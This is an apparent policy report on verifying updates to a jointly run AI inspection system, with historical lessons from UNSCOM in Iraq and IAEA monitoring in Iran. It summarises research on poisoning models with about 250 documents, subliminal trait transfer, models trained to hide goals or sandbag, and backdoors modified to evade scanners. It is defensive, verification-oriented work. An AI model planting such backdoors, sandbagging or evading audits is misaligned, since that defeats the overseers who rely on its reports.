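Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, finds that if an attacker plants a backdoor only through the answers attached to ordinary training examples, a defender can reconstruct the rule that triggers it. The defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The attacker's training run learned the rule from those examples, so the defender can repeat the run and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way. Kaneko tested this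 on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was hard.

B would seldom have labelled examples of a trigger it had never seen, and Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a backdoor, not detecting one. But the result helps show which parts of the training B should control, because the proof doesn't cover an attacker who tampers with the random numbers, edits the weights directly or designs special training inputs. Two states can rule out tampering with the random numbers and direct edits by checking the training run, so the training data is what B still needs to control.

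### How little poison is enough

Poisoned data is training material that someone has altered to give a model a hidden behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports how much of it an attacker needs. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

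The backdoor worked in models of every size when 250 documents were used, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

The team also retrained an existing model with 8 billion weights, which is closer to what A would do to an inspection AI. Here too, whether the poisoning worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. The retrained model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

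Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, and teaching an inspection AI to overlook one kind of violation might take more than 250 examples. The experiments also stopped at 13 billion weights. But attackers have already tried something similar outside the laboratory. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code collections that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get round the model's safety rules.

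Because the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, B is much safer if the update uses little data. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are hidden among a million. A reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 2.5 per cent chance of coming across one, and would have to read 10,000 to raise that to 92 per cent. If the whole update uses only 10,000 documents, reading 100 gives a 92 per cent chance, and a small team could read them all.

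### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Reading everything helps only if the reviewers can recognise a harmful example. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, then trained a second model on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model often named the one the first had been told to love.

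Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on how the second model is trained. It appeared with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. It weakened if the added set was too small or too large, and it disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights.

The standing instructions also mattered. In one series, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training at the most effective setting, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers when given the same instructions as during training, but in only 12.9 per cent without them. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to pass on behaviour.

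That is fairly reassuring, but Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its retraining service works, so nobody outside can tell whether LoRA explains those cases. An inspection AI would also have the same agreed instructions in training and in service, which is when the effect was usually strongest. B could reasonably refuse training data written by a model that A controls, and ask for full retraining instead of LoRA.

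### Searching a finished model

In an exercise Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams of people examined a model trained to exploit flaws in its own scoring system and to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the aim. The same people cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with an AI investigator.

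They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was to praise the work of Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The investigator, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An examination counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

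The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs by chatting with the models. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that read a model's internal activity did worse than the best tool. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points.

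A stronger investigator might well do better, since Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models. But the investigator knew that something was hidden in each model and had ten guesses. B would not know whether anything was hidden, and a wrong guess would mean accusing A of sabotage.

*Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a contest, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, that is closer to the work of an inspection AI. One team trained five models, some to sandbag (perform below their real ability in a test) and others as decoys, and a second team tried to tell them apart with ten methods. A rigged inspection AI would behave much like the sandbagging models if it analysed most records competently but failed on a rival's hidden project.

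The second team learned almost nothing from the models' answers, because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models very closely. It had more success with probes, small programs trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The first team then gave its models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, and these set off so many false alarms that the second team lost confidence in the probes. The institute concluded that the promising methods need deeper access than outside testers often get. B should therefore insist on access to the weights, at a shared site if necessary.

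### Scanners, and comparison with the old version

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for triggers without knowing them in advance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that models with a backdoor tend to reveal fragments of the examples used to plant it, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and ranks the likely triggers. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, which makes the search easier.

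*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

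Microsoft says the scanner works less well when the hidden behaviour varies, and it tested no model above 14 billion weights. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the suspect model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This weakness matters because a trigger that A chose to fool an inspection AI would probably be a subject or a style of record rather than a password.

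B has an advantage over most people who scan models because it also has the version it accepted earlier. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares methods for finding what retraining has changed. Each method turns the differences between two models into ranked lists of words. If a model had been secretly trained to talk about whales, a good method would rank "whale" near the top. The best method ranked a word that named the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

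These results are encouraging for B, but they come from one model with only 4 billion weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues also knew which word to look for when they scored the lists, whereas B's experts would have to judge which words looked suspicious. The researchers then modified the backdoors to evade detection, and no single method worked against every modification, so B should use several that compare different things.

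They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections turned out to be effects of ordinary retraining. Without such controls, B could easily block an honest repair.

A clean test result reassures B only if the test would probably have caught the kind of backdoor A would use. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the update is rigged, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test finds 88 per cent of backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.3 per cent. If it finds 22 per cent, a clean result lowers it only to 8 per cent. If A were dishonest, it would read the same research as B and choose a kind of backdoor that the tests usually miss.

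### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

B might not need to find a backdoor if the parties could disable it. In the British contest, retraining on a single correct example from the test restored every sandbagging model to full performance. The method also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it could not show which ones had been. It requires someone to know what a correct answer looks like, which is difficult for open-ended work such as judging whether a training run is forbidden.

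Other attempts have had mixed results. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But Microsoft points out that earlier backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their backdoors based on digital signatures can survive further training. They also consider adding random noise to every input so that the attacker's small alterations no longer work. The defender must know roughly how large the alterations are, though, and an attacker who expects the noise can make them larger.

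Extra training meant to clean a model is itself an update, so both parties would have to approve it, and A could suspect B of using it to plant a backdoor.

### Repeating the training

The parties could instead check how A produced the update. They first agree on the starting weights, the training program, the data and every setting, and each party keeps hashes of these. Training also needs random numbers, for example to shuffle the data. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can hide a backdoor by choosing these numbers, so the parties should generate them together. Each party picks a long random number and gives the other its hash. They then reveal the numbers, check them against the hashes and add them up. Neither can choose the total, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's.

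The training program then saves and hashes a copy of the weights at regular intervals. B repeats the run and compares hashes. If the final hashes match, B has the model the agreed recipe produces, and A has not edited the weights or swapped the data during training.

Joint custody complicates this check, because a party that repeated the training in its own laboratory would have a complete copy of the model. The reruns would have to take place under joint guard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes small groups of processors that both sides can physically secure, but lists building them among the remaining tasks.

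An honest rerun can also produce a different hash, because computers round their results and the order of a sum affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI processors divide long sums among many small units, and the order in which they combine the results can change from one run to the next. Each training step builds on the one before, so the differences can grow.

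The parties can avoid this by using identical processors and software that always adds in the same order, though this usually makes training slower. The hashes should then match exactly. But if each side insists on a machine from its own manufacturer, to guard against a rigged chip, the last digits will probably differ.

In that case B can start from one of the saved copies, repeat a short stretch of training, and check that the result is close to the next saved copy. The parties have to agree in advance how large a difference to allow. A generous limit might leave room for a small deliberate change, but honest runs would fail a strict one.

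Repeating only some of the stretches saves money but catches less. Suppose the run has 100 stretches and B repeats ten, chosen at random after A has handed over all the hashes. B has a 90 per cent chance of catching A if A tampered with 20 stretches, but only a 10 per cent chance if A tampered with one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by RAND researchers, also lists as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

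The parties can afford to rerun every small update in full, but probably not the original training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the model has a trillion weights, the update uses 10,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and a processor performs 400 trillion calculations a second and costs $2 an hour. The rerun would take about 70 processor-hours and cost $140, although the parties would need many processors at once to hold the model. Training the whole model from scratch on 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that Souly and colleagues used for their largest models, would cost about $167 million at the same prices.

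Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the model learns from the scores. Repeating this takes more computation because the model has to write the answers first. A difference in one digit can also change an answer and therefore everything the model learns afterwards. B would have good reason to prefer updates that use a fixed set of examples.

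A matching rerun shows that the recipe produced the model, but not that the recipe was harmless. If both parties accepted 250 poisoned documents, both runs would produce the same backdoor and the same hash. Both runs would also reproduce a fault in the starting weights, and the hashes would still match. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that checking is much harder when the trainer supplies expertise as well as computing power. A would be in that position, since it discovered the flaw and knows which examples should correct it.

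### What B could ask for before signing

B could start by asking for a small change, but the number of altered weights is a poor measure of size, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted all their hidden behaviours with LoRA, which trains only a small set of additional weights. The experiments better support asking for a small set of training data, which B's experts can read in full and use to repeat the training with little compute.

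A stated purpose also helps, though less. If A says the update is meant to help the AI recognise one way of disguising a training run, B's experts know what should change. They can compare the two versions, use a control model to see what ordinary retraining does, and ask A about any unrelated words that come up. The research supports this method for finding questions to ask, but not for proving that the update has no hidden changes.

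The poisoning experiments give the two sides good reason to assemble the training data jointly, because data is the main thing a rerun cannot check. Each side could contribute examples and reject any of the other's. They could also collect twice as many examples as they need and pick half at random after collection closes. A party that needed 250 poisoned examples in the final set would then have to plant about 500, and the other side would have twice as many chances to notice one.

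This demand conflicts with A's wish to keep the flaw secret, because the most useful training examples would be disguised training runs. The extra human inspections that begin when A discloses the flaw would reduce the danger of exposing it. A could also write examples that show the general pattern without the details of the case it found, but the repair might then work less well.

A full rerun with jointly generated random numbers is the best supported of the five demands, within its limits. It rules out secret edits to the weights without relying on any test for backdoors. B should refuse to sign if A will not allow a full rerun, unless the update is too large to repeat.

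The last demand is to run the new version on trial beside the old one. This is a weak test, because a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, and A could wait until the trial was over to use it. The trial becomes more useful if it never ends. The parties could keep both versions running and treat a record as suspicious if either one flags it, so the new version could only add alarms, like the small programs that can repair some flaws without retraining. At worst, the new version would miss the additional violations it was meant to catch, leaving B no worse off than before the update.

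This arrangement fits what Banerjee and Aarne call AI control, which focuses on blocking harm while a model runs, since nobody may ever be certain that the model is clean. They consider it one of four defences, along with secure infrastructure, checks on data and checks on models, and describe all four as "significantly underdeveloped". Running two versions would take roughly twice as much computing, and the parties would still have to restrict each version's output to stop it leaking secrets.

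It would also not help with an update meant to reduce false alarms, since the old version would keep raising them. For such an update, B would have to rely on the rerun and the joint data, and could fairly ask A to wait while B's experts read every example.

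## UNSCOM in Iraq: an inspectorate compromised by a member's intelligence service

Two states could carefully check an update to an inspection AI, sign it, and still find months later that somebody had tampered with the system. They would then have to decide whether to keep using it and how much of its past work to trust. The United Nations faced a similar problem in 1999, when American newspapers reported that US intelligence had eavesdropped on Iraq with the help of the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), the body that was disarming the country.

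### An inspectorate on loan

The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991, after the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. It was supposed to declare all of these weapons, and UNSCOM would check the declarations and supervise the weapons' destruction. The IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons.

UNSCOM started without a formal budget. Buchanan (2001), who was UNSCOM's spokesman, recalls in *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* that governments provided and paid the professional staff. The British Foreign Office paid his salary. France sent gas masks and protective suits, Britain sent computers, the United States sent laboratory equipment and Germany provided helicopters. The UN paid only the support staff, such as secretaries and accountants, and the inspectors' local expenses.

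*Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNSCOM's successor UNMOVIC, acknowledges that many countries lent UNSCOM their best experts, especially in the early years. But it says UNSCOM's closeness to some governments created a strong perception that it was under American and, to a lesser degree, British influence.

A Security Council review panel chaired by Amorim, a Brazilian ambassador, concluded that most of Iraq's forbidden weapons programmes were gone (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels established*). It reported that UNSCOM had destroyed or otherwise accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles, and had supervised or confirmed the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. The panel also heard that critical gaps remained in what UNSCOM knew about biological weapons.

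UNSCOM had already revised some of its findings once, for reasons unrelated to espionage. In August 1995 Hussein Kamal, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and UNSCOM then obtained a large cache of documents. *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999) enclosed a report in which UNSCOM admitted that Iraq had substantially misled it for four years. Most of the favourable conclusions it had to revise were based on taking Iraq's declarations at face value. After that, UNSCOM put more weight on documents and physical evidence.

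### Two eavesdropping operations

The newspapers described two separate operations. The US government confirmed the first, which UNSCOM's leaders had known about. UNSCOM wanted to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons, so in 1996 and 1997 its inspectors carried commercial radio scanners that picked up the coded messages of Saddam Hussein's security forces. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis.

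According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the material relevant to disarmament and kept other material. American officials argued that this was unavoidable because the same Iraqi units guarded both the weapons and the regime. The first newspaper reports claimed that the material had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998.

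The evidence for the second operation is weaker. Gellman (1999) described it in The Washington Post on 2 March, relying on documents and anonymous officials. UNSCOM had cameras at many of the about 300 sites it monitored remotely. For three years inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman's sources said that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas inside them to intercept Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM did not know about this and gained nothing from it. One official explained that the United States did not want to depend on a multinational body for its access.

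American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the teams had included spies. Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness* quotes a New York Times report of 7 January 1999 in which officials said that American spies had worked undercover as inspectors. The same day, a senior official told reporters that everyone the United States had placed on UNSCOM worked for UNSCOM. By March, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department would no longer repeat a categorical denial, but they did not confirm Gellman's report.

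Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing of the second operation. Ekeus doubted that it was possible, because the relays stood in the open and Iraqi agents kept taking them apart. Gellman's sources said the CIA had told Duelfer about the operation. Duelfer did not return the newspaper's calls. Buchanan said in 2001 that he did not know how much of the story was true. He thought people had given too much attention to the spying and not enough to the thousands of inspectors who had done dangerous work well.

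Gellman's report is detailed and the US government would not deny it, which makes it more credible, but the public evidence doesn't prove it. Iraq had been accusing the inspectors of spying since 1991 and had barred American inspectors for a time. The confirmed operation alone shows that Iraq's complaint had some basis by 1996, though Iraq was also hiding weapons from the inspectors.

If Gellman's account is right, there were warning signs. UNSCOM's technical staff noticed unexplained radio bursts from the ground when American spy planes flew over, but could not trace them. The engineer who designed the relays told UNSCOM very little about his "maintenance" trips, and the commission's director of operations, Colonel James Moore, clashed with him repeatedly. The United States had lent UNSCOM both the engineer and Moore, his supervisor, so it could remove either one if he asked questions. It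 eventually recalled Moore.

### How the inspections ended

Iraq stopped cooperating well before the first detailed newspaper reports of American eavesdropping appeared on 6 January 1999. It banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. It relented in November under the threat of air strikes, but Butler's report in December was unfavourable. The inspectors left on 16 December, immediately before American and British aircraft began bombing. Iraq then refused to discuss their return until the UN lifted its economic sanctions.

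The reports therefore can't have caused Iraq's refusal, though Iraq's own suspicions may have contributed. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors since 1991. The Security Council had also split. The United States and Britain wanted complete disarmament before sanctions ended, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift sanctions and rely on monitoring. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) blames the bombing for UNSCOM's end. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq was increasingly annoyed by intrusive inspections and used the spying allegations as an excuse.

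The espionage probably had its greatest effect on UNSCOM's future. Iraq might have kept UNSCOM out even without it, but reports of it made it much harder to argue that the same body should go back. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term.

On 17 December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Resolution 1284 passed with 11 votes for and none against, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (United Nations, 1999). Iraq didn't let the new body in for almost three years. UNMOVIC's inspections ran from November 2002 to March 2003 (Taylor, *Building on the Experience*, 2004).

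Iraq had no UNSCOM or UNMOVIC inspectors for nearly four years. The remote cameras had also stopped, so no recordings built up for inspectors to collect, unlike in Iran two decades later. Amorim's panel had warned in March 1999 that re-establishing what Iraq possessed would be difficult and that the lost confidence might be irretrievable. UNMOVIC later concluded that Iraq had worked on forbidden missiles during the gap.

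### What UNMOVIC changed

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of professional staff | Their own governments | The UN |
| Running costs | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, then a share of Iraq's oil sales from 1996 | A share of Iraq's oil sales |
| Equipment | Mostly lent or given by governments | Mostly bought by UNMOVIC, whose own staff were responsible for installing and maintaining it |
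| Intelligence | Governments supplied it and also analysed UNSCOM's recordings | Governments could supply it but were to get nothing back |

The organisational plan for the new commission, UNMOVIC (United Nations, 2000), put most staff under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC could accept experts free of charge only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. Only the chairman or a single office could receive intelligence, and it had to concern the commission's task. Staff could still ask a government for clarification, which could reveal a little about what the inspectors were interested in.

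UNSCOM received 0.8 per cent of Iraq's oil revenue. The UN originally allowed Iraq to export $2 billion of oil every six months, so UNSCOM's share came to $16 million, which roughly matched its cash costs. No donor government could cut off the inspectors' funding, although Iraq could have reduced it by exporting less.

UNMOVIC still borrowed a few specialists, including communications staff, and some unusual equipment such as ground-penetrating radar. Gellman's sources said the spies had worked in UNSCOM's communications, so the new rules left a small part of the old risk. The Washington Institute later objected that the redesign gave the Security Council closer control over the chairman, which made the inspectors less independent and left them reliant on a supportive Council. UNMOVIC inspected for only about four months, too short a time to show whether the new rules would have kept an intelligence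 service out.

States could copy most of these rules for an inspection AI. A joint body, rather than a government or a developer, could employ the engineers who maintain it and buy the machines. But most of the rules depend on people keeping their word. An article on AI monitoring in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, argues that the inspected state should be able to check what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore information they do not need. The article calls it conjecture whether this can work against a determined state.

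### When every copy has the same fault

The reported antennas leaked Iraq's secrets, but nobody claimed that they altered the camera pictures. UNSCOM's weapons findings could therefore remain credible despite the scandal, and Amorim's panel largely endorsed them 25 days after Gellman's article. But eleven of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM, so a sceptic could have asked for a more independent review.

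A compromised inspection AI might also leak secrets, but worse, it could give false reports. The antennas were reportedly only in the relay stations, whereas a fault that arrives in an update is in every copy of the AI. Comparing the copies would not reveal the fault because they would all make the same mistake.

Suppose states A and B each host a copy of the inspection AI, which reports on both states every day. On day 300, B's engineers discover that it ignores any record containing a certain rare phrase. The parties must then decide which of the 300 days of reports they can still believe.

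Each state may prefer a different date for the start of the tampering. If the AI reported a violation by A on day 50, A could say that the tampering began on day 40 and the report is worthless. If the AI cleared A every day, B could say that all 300 reports are worthless. An innocent A would then have to show that the clean reports came before the tampering, or prove from scratch that it had hidden nothing. In its account of Iraq, UNMOVIC calls proving a negative a recipe for "unending inspections".

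A state that expected an old violation to come up in negotiations might even plant a fault in the AI, arrange for someone to find it, and then dispute everything the AI had ever reported.

### Records that would date the tampering

Regular joint checks of the hashes would narrow the period in doubt. The parties would need to hash the instructions, tools and firmware as well as the weights, on a computer they both trust. If everything matched on day 270 but not on day 300, someone changed the system in between, and the reports from those 30 days are the most suspect. An attacker could also have made a change between two earlier visits and reversed it before the second, so the parties would want a signed attestation with each report, although attestations are less reliable when the machine is in a rival's building.

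If the hashes matched on every visit, the fault was probably in a version that both states had accepted. They could find out which one if they had kept a copy of each version under joint custody. Suppose they accepted versions on days 0, 90, 180 and 270, and B's engineers test all four with records that contain the phrase. If only the last two fail, the fault arrived with the day 180 update and did not affect the first 180 days of reports. If the parties also kept the training data and a note of who contributed each example, they might learn how the fault got in and which side was responsible.

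They would also need a log that nobody could rewrite without being noticed. Each day's entry would contain the report, the version of the AI that produced it, a hash of the records the AI had read, and a hash of the previous day's entry. Changing the entry for day 40 would change its hash, so the entry for day 41 would no longer match, and so on up to the present. Both states would take home the newest hash every day. If A replaced the entry for day 40 on day 300, B would notice that the log no longer matched the hashes it had saved. A foreign party could take home a hash without taking any of the host's secrets, so hashes would be easier to share than a copy of the log.

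This log would show what the AI reported and when, but not whether the reports were true. To check that, a repaired version of the AI would have to reread the 120 days of original records from day 180 onwards, so the parties would need to have kept those records under joint lock. An AI could probably do this much faster than human inspectors. In July 2001, about 19 months after UNSCOM was dissolved, UNMOVIC's staff were still going through UNSCOM's archive to list the unresolved questions.

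The host would have good reason to object to such an archive because, as the War on the Rocks article warns, future AI systems may be able to infer more from it. The parties could agree to delete the original records after a fixed period and keep only the hashes, but the period would have to be longer than a fault is likely to go unnoticed. About three years passed between the start of the operation Gellman described and his article, so deleting the records after one year would be risky.

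These records would not be enough if someone had altered the machine to report false hashes. The parties would also need to record who opened it, why, and which parts they replaced, and they should keep the old parts for examination. UNSCOM could have judged Gellman's story better if it had known exactly what the engineer did on his maintenance trips.

Once the parties knew when the fault began, they could return to the last version that passed the test while they prepared a replacement. That version would lack later repairs, so human inspectors would have to cover what it missed. A long gap would be dangerous because, in Aarne and Petrie's model, cheating is more worthwhile when it is detected late.

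UNMOVIC kept UNSCOM's archive and perhaps a third of its experienced staff. The parties to an inspection AI could likewise keep a compromised version's logs and test records, but they should be wary of training its successor on anything it had written, because the successor might pick up a hidden trait through subliminal learning.

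## The monitoring cameras in Iran: an inspector withdrawn in stages

UNSCOM's cameras stopped when it left Iraq, but the IAEA's cameras in Iran kept recording for more than 15 months after the government stopped letting the agency see the images. Between 2021 and 2026, the agency gradually lost its ability to monitor Iran's nuclear programme, partly because of Iran's decisions and partly because of two wars. States that share an inspection AI might also stop cooperating gradually, so they would need to agree beforehand on who keeps the records and which promises would still bind them.

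### Recordings under seal

In a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It also let the IAEA monitor much more than its ordinary safeguards agreement required. The extra monitoring included cameras in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its commitments step by step.

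The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), one of a series of reports with that title, covers the first cut in monitoring. On 15 February 2021, Iran wrote to the agency that it would stop the extra monitoring measures eight days later, as a new law required. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, had already warned that the agency might be unable to recover the knowledge it would need to resume the work later. He went to Tehran, and on 21 February the two sides agreed to continue monitoring in some form for up to three months. The equipment would keep running, but Iran would store the recordings without showing them to the agency.

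Ali-Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said Iran would release the camera recordings only if the United States lifted its sanctions within three months. Otherwise, Iran would delete the recordings and take down the cameras (Press TV's *Iran to delete IAEA cameras' data if US sanctions not lifted* (2021)).

This was a form of escrow, but without an independent holder. Iran stored the recordings, set the condition and decided whether anyone had met it. The IAEA could not meet it, because only the United States could lift American sanctions, and the United States was not a party to the understanding. The condition also changed, and by April 2022 Iran's acting envoy was asking for full restoration of the 2015 deal, according to Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*.

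The IAEA reported in September 2021 that, under a further agreement that month, the stored memory cards carried two seals, one from the IAEA and one from Iran. A broken seal would have shown that someone had opened a container. But Iran held the containers, and the seals could not stop it from opening them or destroying the cards.

### Extensions, and a missing memory unit

When the three months ran out, the two sides agreed on one more month, IAEA records show. The IAEA reported that Grossi wrote to Tehran a week before that extension expired on 24 June and that Iran had not replied by 25 June. Iran's ambassador to the agency wrote on Twitter that keeping the recordings had been a "political decision" and that the agency was not "entitled" to them, according to The Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace.

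Iran could stop the cameras without ordering them off, by delaying the inspectors who serviced them. The cameras' memory cards and batteries needed replacing at least every three months, and inspectors missed the visit due on 24 August, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). Iran let them in four weeks late, after Grossi had travelled to Tehran again. An inspection AI whose licence had to be renewed on site would give its host the same opportunity, since the host could delay the visit.

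One set of recordings was incomplete long before the arrangement ended. In June 2021 someone attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran. Iran blamed Israel and removed the four cameras there. When inspectors saw the cameras in September, one was in pieces, another was severely damaged and two looked intact, Bloomberg (2021) reported. The memory and recording unit of the camera in pieces were missing. Iran said the attack had destroyed that camera, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*. Grossi said "We have doubts about that" when asked whether the memory unit could have vanished in the attack (AFP's *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data* (2021)).

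Nobody outside Iran could tell an accident from a deliberate removal. Iran turned inspectors away from Karaj on 26 September and allowed new cameras only in December, so the agency could not be sure the workshop had made nothing in between.

The agency learned nothing at the time even from the cameras that were working. In 2022 it had cameras at a new workshop in Esfahan but, as the International Crisis Group notes, could not confirm whether production had begun there because it could not see the recordings. Sealed records can let an inspector catch a violation later, but they cannot provide a warning while there is still time to act.

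### The removal of 27 cameras

On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA to remove the extra equipment, and inspectors started the next day. By 11 June they had removed 27 cameras, a device that measured enrichment at the Natanz plant, and a flow meter at a plant making heavy water, which some reactors need. They stored everything at the sites under IAEA seals. About 40 other cameras stayed in place because the ordinary safeguards agreement covered them (World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*).

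According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the agency might still be able to check whether Iran's declarations were consistent, but only if the recordings stayed sealed and the equipment was back within three to four weeks. The equipment did not come back in time.

In September the IAEA listed what it would then need from Iran, including all related production records and wider access for inspectors. It would also have to check that the recordings made between February 2021 and June 2022 were complete and accurate. In November the IAEA added that even if all this went well, it would have great difficulty confirming what Iran had produced in the five months without cameras. At that point the recordings were still under seal in Iran.

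By May 2025 the agency had concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that this "will not be possible to restore" (IAEA (2025)). It dated the loss to early 2021, which implies that Iran never released the recordings.

### Why a later return does not fill the gap

Suppose a workshop can make at most ten centrifuge rotors a day, and Iran has 1,000 of them when the cameras come down. If inspectors return after 20 days, there can be no more than 1,200. If Iran shows them 1,100, it could be hiding up to 100. After 150 days there could be as many as 2,500, so if Iran showed them 1,100, it could be hiding up to 1,400.

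The inspectors can count the 1,100 rotors and track them from then on. This new count is called a baseline, and diplomats expected any new deal to require one, according to The Star's *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025). But a baseline covers only what the host shows the inspectors. The workshop might have made the missing 1,400 rotors or none of them, and monitoring it in future would not reveal which.

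A gap in the work of an inspection AI can do harm much sooner. Suppose an agreement bans any training run of more than 10²⁵ calculations. A data centre with 10,000 processors, each performing 400 trillion calculations a second, would take 29 days to reach that limit from nothing. A three-week gap would be too short for a forbidden run, but a five-month gap would allow five. A data centre ten times as large would need less than three days. The host could also have done part of the work legally before the gap began. The product would be a file, which is much easier to hide than 1,400 rotors.

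The parties could therefore calculate the longest gap in monitoring they can tolerate at each site and write that limit into the agreement. The IAEA's figure of three to four weeks was a judgement it made once the cameras had started coming down.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

Until June 2025 the agency could still measure Iran's uranium, and its inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily. On 12 June its board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing nuclear sites the next day, and the agency stopped its inspections. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and at the end of the month the agency withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. These dates come from the agency's report of 13 November 2026, which Tabnak, an Iranian news site, published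 in Persian.

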